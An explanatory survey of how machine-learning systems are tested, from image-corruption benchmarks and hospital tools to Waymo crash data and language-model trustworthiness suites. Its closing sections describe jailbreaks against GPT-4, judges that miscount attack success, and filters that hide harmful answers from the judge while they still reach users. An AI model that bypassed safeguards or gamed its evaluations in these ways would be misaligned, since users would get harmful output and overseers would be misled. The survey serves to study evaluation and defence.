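Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*, kept ImageNet's photographs but damaged them. Their benchmark, ImageNet-C, applies 15 corruptions, including noise, motion blur, snow, fog and heavy compression, each at five strengths. Because some corruptions are harder than others, they compare each network's errors with those of AlexNet, an early deep network. For each corruption, they calculate

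corruption error = (sum of the network's five error rates) / (sum of AlexNet's five error rates),

and then average over the 15 corruptions.

AlexNet got 43.5% of undamaged photographs wrong. ResNet-50, a later and widely used network, got 23.9% wrong, a 45% reduction in errors. Its average corruption error was 76.7% of AlexNet's, a reduction of only 23%. Networks had become much more accurate, but corruption still caused about as many extra errors as before.

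Hendrycks and Dietterich discouraged researchers from training on the corruptions in their benchmark, because they intended it to measure how networks handle corruptions that were not in their training data. Earlier studies had found that a network trained on one type of blur may still fail on another.

### Other hospitals, cameras and regions

Real changes are usually messier than added snow. For *WILDS*, Koh, Sagawa and colleagues (2020) worked with specialists in several fields to assemble ten datasets with shifts that occur in practice. In one, a network learns to find tumours in tissue slides from some hospitals and is tested on slides from another, which stains and scans them differently. In a second, it identifies animals in pictures from cameras that were not used in training. In a third, it classifies land use in satellite images taken later than those it was trained on, and it is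 scored on its accuracy in the region where it does worst.

The table also includes a dataset of online comments, on which the network must recognise abuse equally well whichever group of people a comment mentions. The last column gives the best of the results from three training methods designed to handle shifts.

| Task and score | Without the shift | With the shift | With the shift, best special method |
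|---|---|---|---|
| Tumours, accuracy | 93.2 | 70.3 | 68.4 |
| Animals, F1 averaged over species | 47.0 | 31.0 | 32.8 |
| Land use, accuracy in the worst region | 48.6 | 32.3 | 31.7 |
| Abusive comments, accuracy for the worst group | 92.2 (average over all comments) | 56.0 | 70.0 |

A lower score on new data may simply mean that the new data are harder. For land use, Koh and colleagues checked this by training a second network on a mixture that included some of the later images. It scored 48.6% on the same kind of test images, so most of the gap comes from unfamiliarity with the later images. For the tumours, they added one slide from the new hospital to the training data, and accuracy on that hospital's other slides rose from about 71% to about 83%, so unfamiliarity probably explains much of that gap too.

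The benchmark also can't show how often shifts hurt performance, because Koh and colleagues selected datasets with large performance drops. They left out several realistic shifts that made little difference, including one in which a system for recognising objects on the road was used in new locations.

The special methods try to make a network use features that look alike in every hospital or region, or to improve its results for the group where it performs worst. They clearly helped only with the comments. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) reports similar results on seven image collections, where carefully implemented ordinary training did as well as the special methods. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* (2026) attributes most of the gains in earlier papers to inconsistent testing.

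### Shortcut learning

Networks can fail under a shift because they learn shortcuts, cues that accompany the right answer in the training data but not elsewhere. For example, Winkler and co-authors reported in 2019 that a network for diagnosing skin lesions relied strongly on the ink marks around suspicious moles. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) use this case in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* to explain why an ordinary test can encourage reliance on shortcuts.

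The doctor who drew the ink mark may have known things the photograph doesn't show, such as how quickly the lesion had grown. The mark therefore carries extra information about the diagnosis, and a network that doesn't use it will probably score lower on held-out images from the same clinic. But the clinic wants the network's prediction before a doctor has judged the lesion, when there is no mark.

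Shortcuts can also involve an image's background or texture, or doctors' habits that show up in medical records. *Rank-Constrained Adaptation for Reliable Real-World Performance* (2026) reports that shortcuts remain common across benchmarks. *SpurAudio* (2026) shows the effect in models that learn to recognise a kind of sound from one or five recordings. Their accuracy fell when the background noise no longer matched the right class, and fell further when the researchers more often gave a recording the background of a different class.

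### Equal scores, different behaviour

Networks with the same training and the same test score can still use different cues. D'Amour and colleagues call a training procedure underspecified if it can produce many models that do equally well on held-out data but behave differently elsewhere.

Their simplest example is an epidemic forecast. In a standard model, β measures how fast the disease spreads from each infected person, and D is the number of days a person stays infectious. Early in the epidemic, infections grow at a daily rate of about β − 1/D, so early case counts determine only that difference, not β or D separately. If the rate is 0.2, the data fit both β = 0.3 with D = 10 and β = 0.7 with D = 2. Testing on held-out days from the same weeks can't separate the two models, because both predict the same curve. But at the peak, the first predicts that 30% of the population will be infected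 at once, and the second predicts less than 5%.

Something similar can happen with skin images. Suppose every malignant lesion in a collection has both a ragged border and an ink mark, and no benign one has either. A network that uses only the border and one that uses only the ink will both get every test image right. Adding more images from the same collection won't help, because the two cues always appear together. At a clinic without ink marks, the network that uses the ink would miss every cancer.

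D'Amour and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet 50 times, changing only the random seed, which sets the starting weights, among other things. Accuracy on ordinary test images averaged 75.9%, with a standard deviation of 0.11 points. On heavily pixelated images, it averaged 19.7%, with a standard deviation of 2.4 points, more than 20 times as large. A network's accuracy on ordinary images gave little indication of how well it would do on corrupted ones. Accuracy varied much less under some other changes, such as changes in brightness.

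They found differences in medical networks too. Ten networks for detecting eye disease in photographs of the retina varied more on images from a type of camera missing from their training data than on the ordinary test. Two of them had nearly the same calibration on the four familiar types of camera but clearly different calibration on the new one. For ten networks that diagnose skin conditions, accuracy varied more within some skin types than overall. This evidence is weaker because only one skin type showed clearly more variation than chance would suggest, and the researchers describe the analysis as exploratory.

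A hospital therefore can't assume that because one network did well in a stress test, another trained by the same procedure will too. If the developer retrains the network, even on the same data, the new version needs its own stress test.

### Does ordinary accuracy predict accuracy under a shift?

Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found that a model's accuracy on familiar data often predicts its accuracy on shifted data. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple older methods to modern networks, and plotted the two accuracies against each other on the same Φ⁻¹ scale that Recht and colleagues used. For the rebuilt ImageNet test set and for later satellite images, the points lay almost exactly on a line, with R² values of 0.996 and 0.984. (R² is 1 when the points fit a line perfectly and 0 when the line explains none of the variation.) Training for longer,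 or on more data of the same kind, moved a model along the line but not off it.

The tumour slides were an exception. Networks with 95% accuracy on slides from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is no better than guessing, to 95% on slides from the new one. CIFAR-10 photographs with added random noise were also an exception, with an R² of 0.44.

Miller and colleagues partly explain the noise result. They proved that, in a simplified setting, a line appears if the shift is unrelated to the particular model and the random variation in the data keeps the same shape. Ordinary noise changes each pixel independently, whereas neighbouring pixels in photographs tend to vary together. When they added noise with the same pattern of variation as the photographs, R² rose to 0.93.

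The near-perfect lines are compatible with D'Amour and colleagues' results because the two studies compare different sets of models. Miller and colleagues' models range from poor to excellent, so those that score equally on the original test can differ by a few points under changed conditions with little effect on the line's fit. A hospital usually chooses among a few networks that all score well, and those differences may be the most important factor in its choice.

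Teney, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *ID and OOD Performance Are Sometimes Inversely Correlated on Real-world Datasets*, found that models with higher ordinary accuracy sometimes did worse after a shift. In those cases, anyone who chose by ordinary accuracy would have rejected the best models for the new conditions. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy on the wrong line*, found that wrong labels in the training data, combined with many irrelevant features, can cause this. A model can use irrelevant features to memorise the wrong labels, which may do little harm on familiar data but cause errors when those features change.

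Labelled data from the new hospital would show how accurate a network is there, but they are expensive. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) proposes estimating accuracy without labels, from how often different networks give the same answer. The method relies on the kind of regular relation that was missing for the tumour slides, so it may fail in the cases where a hospital most needs the estimate.

### Do artificial corruptions predict natural shifts?

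A network may do better on shifted images simply because it is better at everything. Taori and colleagues therefore measure effective robustness,

ρ = accuracy on shifted images − the accuracy expected from the line for ordinary networks.

A training method that only moves a network along the line has made it more accurate but not more robust, which would require lifting it above the line.

One study tested 204 ImageNet models, 86 of which used methods intended to improve robustness. Effective robustness on the rebuilt ImageNet test set correlated only weakly with effective robustness to artificial corruptions (0.24) and almost not at all with effective robustness to small adversarial changes (−0.05). Only training on larger and more varied data helped with several natural shifts, and it did not always help. In the best case, it reduced the drop in accuracy on the rebuilt test set from 8.6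 points to 7.5.

*The Many Faces of Robustness* (2020) defends the corruption benchmark ImageNet-C with a test on real blurry photographs. Every method that helped on ImageNet-C also helped on these photographs. *Towards Robustness of Neural Networks* (2021) also reports the experiment and gives the number of photographs as 1,000.

The two findings are compatible because artificial blur imitates real blur well, while the photographs in the rebuilt test set differ from the originals in subtler ways than blur. A clinic worried about images blurred by shaky hands could learn something from a blur test, but it would learn much less about how a network will handle patients with different diseases or a laboratory with different stains.

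### When the training data come from the whole web

Models trained on huge collections of images from the web proved more robust. One of the first was OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from images paired with text. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (2022) reports that CLIP models lie well above the line for networks trained on ImageNet. The number of images alone doesn't explain this, since training on a random part of the same collection lowers accuracy but leaves effective robustness unchanged.

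One possible explanation is that the old benchmarks no longer contain anything new to these models. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) searched LAION, a public collection of web images, and easily found noisy, blurred, snowy and heavily compressed pictures like those in ImageNet-C. Training on LAION therefore exposes a model to the kinds of damage that Hendrycks and Dietterich wanted to keep out of training. A high score is still good evidence that such a model can handle blur, but not that it can handle something unfamiliar.

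Similar training images can't be the whole explanation, however. *Does CLIP's Generalization Performance Mainly Stem from High Train-Test Similarity?* (2023) describes models retrained without the images that were closer to the benchmark images than anything in ImageNet. These models lost little accuracy and still did far better on the benchmarks than comparable models trained on ImageNet. But the remaining training images may include many blurred or unusual pictures, and the models could still have learned from those.

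Li, Klein and colleagues built a replacement benchmark with six distortions that are rare even on the web. One rebuilds a photograph out of small, unrelated pictures, and another breaks it into bent vertical lines. They tested 58 models and 19 students. The students saw each image for 2.5 seconds and chose among 16 categories. The models differed far more on these images than on the older benchmarks, but the best models matched or beat the best students. In earlier studies of unfamiliar images, people had usually done better than models.

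This suggests that the best models have learned more than a list of familiar corruptions. But the researchers had to use highly artificial distortions to get images that would be new to the models, so the results are only weak evidence of how the same models would perform with a new scanner or a different group of patients.

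## Studies of systems in use: medicine and driving

Hospitals and car companies have now used machine-learning systems with enough people for researchers to compare the results with predictions from earlier tests. One widely used medical program did much worse than expected from its developer's figures, while the best-documented driverless cars have done well.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection that damages the organs, and about one in three patients who die in US hospitals have it. Doctors can treat it, but it is hard to recognise as it develops. In 2018 Epic Systems released a program that calculated every patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes. The program used logistic regression, a much simpler method than a deep network. More than half of US hospitals use Epic's record-keeping software, and hundreds of hospitals adopted the sepsis program.

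Epic reported an AUROC of 0.76 to 0.83 for its sepsis prediction model. AUROC measures how well a model ranks patients who develop sepsis above those who don't. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021) tested the model on 27,697 patients at the University of Michigan's hospital and found an AUROC of 0.63. The model missed 67% of the 2,552 sepsis cases, although it raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

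Doctors would have had to examine about eight patients with alerts to find one with sepsis. Even this figure overstates the program's usefulness, because doctors had often started treatment in time without it. The program flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received prompt antibiotics, or one for every 38 patients with an alert.

Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures probably comes from how each side defined sepsis. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* explains that Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated the onset to when a clinician intervened, for example by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used clinical criteria and ignored alerts issued after a clinician had acted. Epic had in effect tested how well its program predicted that doctors would recognise sepsis, but hospitals wanted to know about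 sepsis that doctors had not yet recognised.

The program's use of antibiotic orders as inputs made this worse. In the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), the computer scientist Jenna Wiens suggests that some of the health data reflect doctors' suspicions. This would be shortcut learning, like the skin classifier's reliance on doctors' ink marks.

Epic replied that the Michigan team had set a low alert threshold, which produces more false alarms, according to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking debate, researchers question validity of Epic’s sepsis prediction model*. But a higher threshold would have missed even more cases, and AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold.

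Results at other hospitals varied widely. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* cites AUROCs from 0.47, slightly worse than guessing, to 0.83. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* describes a comparison of nine hospitals, in which the program did worse where sepsis was more common and more patients had cancer or several illnesses.

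#### The second version

Epic released a new version of its sepsis prediction model in 2022. It is based on decision trees, and each hospital system can adjust it to its own past patients. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 hospital visits in four US health systems.

| | First version, Michigan | Second version, four health systems |
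|---|---|---|
| AUROC reported by Epic | 0.76–0.83 | 0.83–0.86 |
| AUROC measured by outside researchers | 0.63 | 0.82–0.92 |
| Share of sepsis cases caught | 33% | 60% (set by the researchers) |
| Share of flagged patients who had sepsis | 12% | 13–26% |

The two studies defined sepsis differently, so the columns are only roughly comparable. But the new version also performed better than the old one on the same patients at all four sites, and this time the results were consistent with Epic's own figures.

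The table still overstates the new version's performance. Epic advises hospitals not to use scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers left out patients who developed sepsis in that period. At Michigan, these patients made up 30% of all sepsis cases. The program therefore caught 60% of the remaining 70%, or about 42% of the total.

The researchers chose a separate cut-off score for each site to catch 60% of cases. The cut-off was 14 at Michigan and 37 at Emory Healthcare in Georgia, so a hospital that copied another's could miss many more patients than it expected.

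Once a program is in use, it can also influence the data that researchers use to judge it. Wong, Currey and colleagues counted patients as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both a culture and antibiotics. An alert may prompt a doctor to order them, which can make a false alarm count as a correct prediction. Recorded sepsis rates did not rise noticeably after the new version came into use, so this effect was probably small.

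By August 2025, 731 hospitals were using the new version, but more than 100 healthcare organisations still used the original.

### An eye-screening program in Thai clinics

An accurate program can also work badly in a clinic. Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness, and Thailand has few specialists to check for this damage. Nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to an ophthalmologist, often in batches covering several weeks, and then usually wait another week or two for the results. Google developed a deep network that could give a result within minutes.

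Before trying the program in clinics, researchers compared it with human graders on 25,326 photographs from Thailand's national screening programme. *Deep learning versus human graders for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (2019) states that all of these images were "gradable", meaning clear enough to judge.

Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, watched nurses use the program in 11 clinics and interviewed them. The nurses often took photographs in poor light, with dozens of patients to screen every hour. The developers had designed the program to reject unclear images, and it rejected more than a fifth of the photographs. Patients whose photographs it rejected had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even when the nurse saw no sign of disease. Slow internet connections caused further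 delays. One nurse said that in two hours they had screened only ten patients, who had been waiting since six in the morning.

Rejecting unclear images is a form of selective classification, and it probably prevented wrong diagnoses. The usual tests measure how many errors a program avoids by declining to answer, but they don't count any harm caused by the refusals. A patient without a car, for example, could lose a day's wages because of a refusal.

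*Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* reports that the program was also accurate in Thai practice. In this prospective study of 7,651 patients, the program correctly judged whether patients had sight-threatening disease 94.7% of the time. Retina specialists checked every image as a precaution, so the study is better evidence of the program's accuracy than of how safely clinics could use it without specialists.

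### What regulators see before approval

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell medical devices, including many diagnostic programs. *How Medical AI Devices are Evaluated* (Wu, Wu and colleagues, 2021) reviewed the public records of all 130 AI devices that the FDA approved between 2015 and 2020. Companies had tested many of them only on past patients' data, often from just one or two hospitals, and had tested few in clinics with doctors using them.

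PharmaNewsIntelligence's *Medical AI Device Evaluation Process Could Mask Vulnerabilities* describes an experiment in which researchers trained networks to detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Networks that did well on patients from one medical centre did much worse on patients from two others. The experiment shows that a test at one hospital could easily miss a failure elsewhere. It doesn't show that any approved device fails this way, because the researchers tested only networks they had trained themselves.

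Public records still lacked basic details as the number of devices grew. By July 2023 the FDA had cleared 691 AI devices. The public summaries for 47% of them don't describe the study design, and those for 53% don't give the amount of training data. Companies may have done better tests than they disclosed, but hospitals can't use undisclosed tests to decide what to buy.

The FDA also keeps records of recalls and of harm that people report. These records are useful for finding obvious faults, such as software that crashes, but much less useful for finding a gradual loss of accuracy. If a program misses slightly more cancers at one hospital than at another, each missed cancer looks like an ordinary mistake and may go unreported.

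### A randomised trial of breast screening

None of these studies can show whether patients did better because of the program. When one US hospital began using the first Epic model, the death rate among patients with high scores who had not yet received suitable antibiotics fell from 24.3% to 15.9%. The program may have helped, but the hospital may also have improved its care in other ways, or treated patients who were less severely ill afterwards. Researchers can adjust only for differences they have recorded.

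Random assignment solves this problem. If chance alone decides who gets which kind of care, the groups will be alike on average, even in characteristics nobody measured. Any difference in results too large to be luck must then come from the care.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly divided 105,934 women into two groups. In one group, two radiologists read each breast scan, as is normal in Sweden. In the other, a program decided whether each scan needed one reader or two and helped the readers find suspicious areas.

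The main measure was the number of interval cancers, which are cancers that screening did not detect and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years of the last one. The counts below are approximate and calculated from the published rates.

| | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Share of cancers found at screening | 80.5% | 73.8% |
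| Healthy women correctly cleared | 98.5% | 98.5% |

Screening with AI found a larger share of the cancers, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.031), without more false alarms. It also took less work. Interim results had shown that radiologists had 44% less reading to do, according to ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers*.

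Interval cancers were 12% less common with AI, but this could easily be luck. The two counts differed by 11, and chance alone typically produces a difference of about 13. The 95% confidence interval runs from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. The trial was designed to rule out an increase of more than 20%, and it only just did so.

With AI, radiologists found about 76 more cancers at screening, but only about 11 fewer interval cancers appeared afterwards. If all 76 had been about to cause symptoms, the number of interval cancers should have fallen much further. Some were probably cancers that the next round of screening would have caught, and others might never have caused harm. All 76 count equally towards the share of cancers found at screening. To find out whether AI saves lives, researchers would have to follow the women for longer and compare deaths.

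A benchmark of stored scans could not have provided this evidence, because it measures how well a program labels images, not how radiologists change their decisions when they see its suggestions. It also cannot count a cancer as missed unless someone followed the patient long enough to discover it.

Because the program in the trial both sorted the scans and highlighted suspicious areas, the result doesn't show which of the two helped. The comparison was with two human readers, so the result doesn't directly apply in countries where one radiologist usually reads each scan.

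### Crash rates of driverless cars

Researchers compare the crash rates of driverless cars and human drivers because nobody has randomly assigned journeys to one or the other. Most of the evidence concerns Waymo, formerly Google's self-driving car project, which runs driverless taxis in several US cities.

Simulations had been promising. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every collision when it replaced the driver who had started the crash, and 82% when it replaced the other driver.

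Both Waymo and outside researchers have now published data on the crashes of its self-driving cars. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026) analysed these crashes in *Rise of the machines* for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that US car insurers fund. Waymo publishes its own comparison with human benchmarks, using methods its researchers first set out in journal articles, including *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (2025). Both analyses leave out motorways.

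| | IIHS, 2021–2024 | Waymo, to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Driverless miles | 50 million | 271 million |
| Injury crashes per million miles, Waymo | 0.28 | 0.67 |
| Injury crashes per million miles, human drivers | 1.49 | 3.77 |
| Reduction | 81% | 82% |

The 95% confidence interval for the IIHS figure runs from 68% to 89%. Waymo's published counts imply an interval of about 79% to 85%, but this allows only for chance variation in the number of Waymo's crashes. In an earlier analysis of 7.1 million miles up to October 2023, Waymo's researchers found a reduction of 85%.

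#### How to count human crashes

The two analyses found very similar reductions but different crash rates, because they dealt differently with unreported crashes. For most of this period, federal rules required Waymo to report almost any contact, whereas people don't tell the police about roughly a third of injury crashes and more than half of minor ones. Waymo therefore raises the injury crash rate for human drivers to allow for missing reports. It also gives more weight to the parts of each city where its cars drive most, since crowded districts tend to have more crashes.

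Teoh and colleagues removed Waymo's minor crashes instead of adjusting the human figures. They read the reports on 736 crashes involving several companies' cars and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for only 22%.

This judgement reversed the comparison with human drivers. Waymo's driverless cars were in 372 of these crashes, or about 7.4 per million miles, which would make them look more dangerous than human drivers, who had 4.1 police-reported crashes per million miles. Only 64 of the 372 passed the test, and counting only those put Waymo's rate 68% below the human one.

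The filter seems reasonable. Reports mentioned police involvement in 68% of the crashes the researchers had marked "yes" and 16% of those they had marked "no". Airbag deployments are a further check, because nobody has to judge how serious the crash was. By Waymo's figures, airbag deployments were also 82% less common than for human drivers.

Comparisons can also go wrong if they mix up crashes and vehicles. Suppose two people each drive 100 miles and then hit each other. There has been one crash in 200 miles, but each driver has crashed once in 100 miles. Waymo's rate counts each of its vehicles involved in a crash, so the human rate must count vehicles too. If the human rate counted crashes instead, a company whose drivers were exactly average would seem to crash twice as often as other people.

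#### Other explanations for the gap

Driving skill doesn't explain all of the difference in injuries. Nearly half of the 64 Waymo crashes involved an empty car, so fewer people could be hurt. But empty cars probably explain only a small part of the gap, because Waymo also counts injuries to people outside its cars, and airbags deploy whether or not anyone is inside.

Waymo's cars are also newer than average. Waymo and the insurer Swiss Re published a study of insurance claims that covered 25 million miles and included a comparison with recent models driven by people. Waymo still had 90% fewer injury claims.

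The human average includes people who drive drunk, tired or looking at their phones. That average is the right comparison for estimating what happens when Waymo replaces ordinary driving, but a careful, sober driver would be a harder standard to beat. Waymo notes that nobody has good data on how many miles careful, sober people drive. The cities in its comparison also get little snow, so the results may not apply in places with harsh winters.

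The remaining crashes fit the simulations fairly well. At human rates, Waymo's cars would have been in 404 injury crashes with other vehicles at junctions, but they were in 15. For rear-end crashes, the figures were 169 and 88, a much smaller reduction. Teoh and colleagues found that Waymo's cars were 91% less likely than human drivers to run into the back of another vehicle but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind, which a car can do less to prevent.

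Rare types of crash take many more miles to assess. Teoh and colleagues found three Waymo crashes with cyclists, so their estimate ranged from 62% fewer than for human drivers to nearly four times as many. With the extra miles up to June 2026, Waymo reports nine injury crashes with cyclists, compared with 65 expected at human drivers' rates.

### Why deaths remain hard to compare

Teoh and colleagues found no fatal crashes in Waymo's 50 million driverless miles. Human drivers in the same areas were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, or about 2.2 per 100 million. At that rate, we would expect 1.1 fatal crashes in 50 million miles, with a one-in-three chance of none. By the zero-failure bound, Waymo's true rate could have been up to 2.7 times the human rate.

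Waymo has since driven more than five times as far. This is close to the 275 million miles that a company would need to drive without a death to show that its cars match the national human rate from 2013. At the higher rate in the IIHS data, which counts every vehicle in a fatal crash and leaves out motorways, human drivers would have been in about six fatal crashes over the distance Waymo has driven. Even if Waymo's cars had been in only three, the difference could easily be due to chance.

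Waymo considers its mileage too low for a separate comparison of deaths, so it combines them with serious injuries. At human crash rates, its cars would have been in about 58 such crashes. They were in about three, which is 95% fewer. This is strong evidence that Waymo's cars reduce severe harm overall, but it is weaker evidence about deaths alone, because most of the 58 expected crashes would have been non-fatal.

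### What the crash record leaves out

A crash rate measures the whole service, including the sensors, the choice of streets and the remote staff whom Waymo's cars can ask for advice. If a new version of the network became worse at recognising cyclists, careful braking might prevent any extra crashes and leave the rate unchanged. In Tempe, by contrast, Uber's car delayed braking and its operator was inattentive, so nothing made up for the perception errors. Waymo also combines miles from many software versions, so its figures can't show whether the latest version is better or worse than the one before.

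Waymo's comparison with human drivers excludes crashes in which nothing touches its car, because police data on human drivers also leave out cars that weren't touched. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos*, an independent review of 78 serious crash reports, describes one such crash, in which an SUV tried to pass a Waymo on a motorway and hit a pickup truck, which went through a railing and fell more than 15 feet. The exclusion makes the comparison fair, but it could hide a tendency of Waymo's cars to provoke other people's crashes.

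Crash data also arrive late. Waymo's cars had to drive 50 million miles among other road users before Teoh and colleagues could estimate the injury rate this well, just as hospitals relied on Epic's first model for years before the Michigan study.

Even late evidence is missing for other companies. US rules require operators to report crashes but not miles, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) points out, and only Waymo publishes enough mileage data for a comparison. Waymo's rival Cruise stopped driverless operations in October 2023 after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian. Teoh and colleagues judged 41 of Cruise's driverless crashes serious enough to report to the police, but without its mileage they could not calculate whether its cars crashed more or less often than human drivers.

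## Test suites that score language models on trustworthiness

Language models are harder to test than Waymo's cars, which do one job and whose serious failures usually leave a damaged vehicle that someone can count. The same model may draft a letter, answer a medical question and write software, and newer models also operate other programs on a user's behalf. Most requests have many acceptable answers, so testers can't just compare an answer with a correct label. They need some way to judge whether text or a series of actions is harmful, biased or false.

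### DecodingTrust and TrustLLM

Researchers first measured the trustworthiness of language models with broad test suites. *DecodingTrust* (2023) focuses on two OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, because people were proposing to use such models in healthcare and finance. It covers toxicity (insulting or hateful text), stereotypes, fairness, privacy, machine ethics and three forms of robustness: to deliberately altered text, to text unlike the training data, and to misleading examples in the prompt.

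GPT-4 was usually more trustworthy than GPT-3.5 on standard benchmarks, but it was more vulnerable to jailbreaks, which are prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards. The researchers suggest that this may be because GPT-4 follows instructions more precisely, including misleading ones. If so, the same skill made the model both more useful and easier to misuse, and an overall ranking of the two models would hide that tradeoff.

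TrustLLM, which followed in 2024, set out principles for eight areas but tested only six: truthfulness, safety, fairness, robustness, privacy and machine ethics. It left out transparency and accountability, which are hard to measure with a set of prompts because they depend mostly on what a company publishes and who answers for its mistakes. According to the review *Towards Trustworthy AI* (2024), TrustLLM tested 16 models on more than 30 datasets. Commercial models generally did better than open ones, and models that were more useful on ordinary tasks also tended to be more trustworthy. *TrustLDM* (2026) cites a study of open models in which more capable models were not always more trustworthy.

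The scores soon became outdated. Gupta and colleagues describe such suites as snapshots of a single point in time, and OpenAI has since replaced both models that DecodingTrust examined. The prompts are also public, so newer models may have been trained on them. A better score on the old prompts is therefore weak evidence that a newer model is more trustworthy.

### From a prompt to a number

DecodingTrust adapts its toxicity test from an earlier benchmark, RealToxicityPrompts. The tester gives the model the beginning of a sentence and has it write 25 continuations, because its output is partly random. A separate program, Google's Perspective API, then scores the toxicity of each continuation from 0 to 1.

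The tester takes the highest of the 25 scores for each prompt and averages these maximums over all the prompts to get the expected maximum toxicity. The toxicity probability is the share of prompts for which at least one continuation scores 0.5 or more.

The number of attempts has a large effect. If each continuation has a chance q of scoring at least 0.5, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of n continuations does so is

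1 − (1 − q)ⁿ.

With q at 2%, the same model has a 2% chance of producing something offensive in one attempt, a 40% chance of doing so at least once in 25 attempts, and an 87% chance in 100. The first figure is closest to the risk for a user who asks once, and the last is more relevant to someone who keeps trying until the model produces something offensive.

The score also depends on the program that assigns it. The program may rate a history lesson that quotes a slur as more toxic than a politely worded argument for denying a group its rights, in which case the score measures offensive wording better than it measures harm.

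### Later suites

*On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) tests language models in the same six areas as TrustLLM. Its platform, TrustGen, generates new test cases, which makes it harder for developers to train on the answers.

*TrustLDM* presents a suite for language diffusion models, which start with blanked-out text and fill in many words at once over several rounds, whereas most language models write one word after another. Diffusion models may have weaknesses that older suites don't test for. The paper also criticises existing suites for using fixed prompts and scoring methods, which leave them open to data leakage and to developers who tune a model for the leaderboard.

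MLCommons, a consortium of companies and universities, released a safety benchmark called AILuminate in December 2024. It tests whether chatbots give unsafe answers in 12 categories of hazard, including violent crime, self-harm and privacy. MLCommons keeps the official prompts secret and uses other models to judge the answers. Most of the grades compare a chatbot with a reference based on existing open models. A chatbot gets "good", for example, if its rate of unsafe answers is between 0.5 and 1.5 times that of the reference. Buyers can use these grades to compare products, but a chatbot about as safe as the reference may not be safe enough for a clinic.

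### Are attacks on language models harder to study?

*Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* (Rando, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) argues that research on language models is in a worse position than earlier work on image classifiers, and that the problems have become harder to define, solve and evaluate. Two of its four authors, Nicholas Carlini and Florian Tramèr, had helped show that many defences for image classifiers were weaker than their developers reported.

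An attack on an image classifier has worked if the classifier gives a wrong label. An attack on a language model has usually worked if the model gives a harmful answer, which is harder to check because harm has no formal definition. Even human judges often can't tell whether a set of dangerous instructions would work if they lack expert knowledge.

The attacker's options have no natural limit either. Image researchers restricted the size of the change because turning a picture of a cat into a picture of a dog isn't an interesting attack. But a chatbot should never produce certain text, whatever the user types, so researchers usually allow any input. Some also let the attacker retrain the model. Without a common limit like the 8/255 in image tests, two defences are difficult to compare. It isn't even clear what counts as an attack, because a user who asks a model to repeat a harmful passage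 will get harmful text that the user already had.

These gaps make defences harder to build and test. A mathematical guarantee, such as the one from randomised smoothing, needs a precise definition of what the attacker may do. Automatic searches for attacks also work poorly on text, because text can't be adjusted in tiny steps as pixel values can. People still find stronger attacks than these searches do, so a model that withstands an automatic attack may still be easy to defeat.

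#### Models as judges

People can't read every answer in a large test, so researchers often use another language model to judge which answers are harmful. One of several problems Rando and colleagues point out is that many of these judges count every answer that isn't a refusal as a successful attack. Suppose a model refuses 60 of 100 harmful requests, gives useless answers to 25 and dangerous answers to 15. The attack succeeded 15% of the time, but such a judge would report 40%.

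A judge can also make a defence look more effective than it is. Suppose a model produces 200 harmful answers, of which the judge can recognise 150. If the developer adds a filter that works the same way as the judge, the filter may block exactly those 150. The judge will then find no harmful answers, although 50 still reach users. Attackers can also fool judges, as they can fool other models.

Researchers often can't repeat a test because companies change their products without notice. A product may also include filters as well as the model. If a published attack stops working, an outsider can't tell whether the company made the model more robust or just blocked that attack.

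Researchers traditionally measured privacy by how well an attacker could tell whether a particular record was in the training data. They knew which records the model was trained on and could compare them with held-out records from the same source. This is harder with large language models because developers rarely publish their training data, and the data contain many near-copies. A model could describe the plot of a Harry Potter novel after training on reviews but not the book itself. Retraining the model without the book would show whether the book made a difference, but it costs too much.

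#### Alternative views

Rando and colleagues discuss four objections to their view:

- **The field is finally studying real attackers.** Researchers always knew that tiny pixel changes were a simplified problem, and they could have set similar artificial limits for text. They mostly chose not to.
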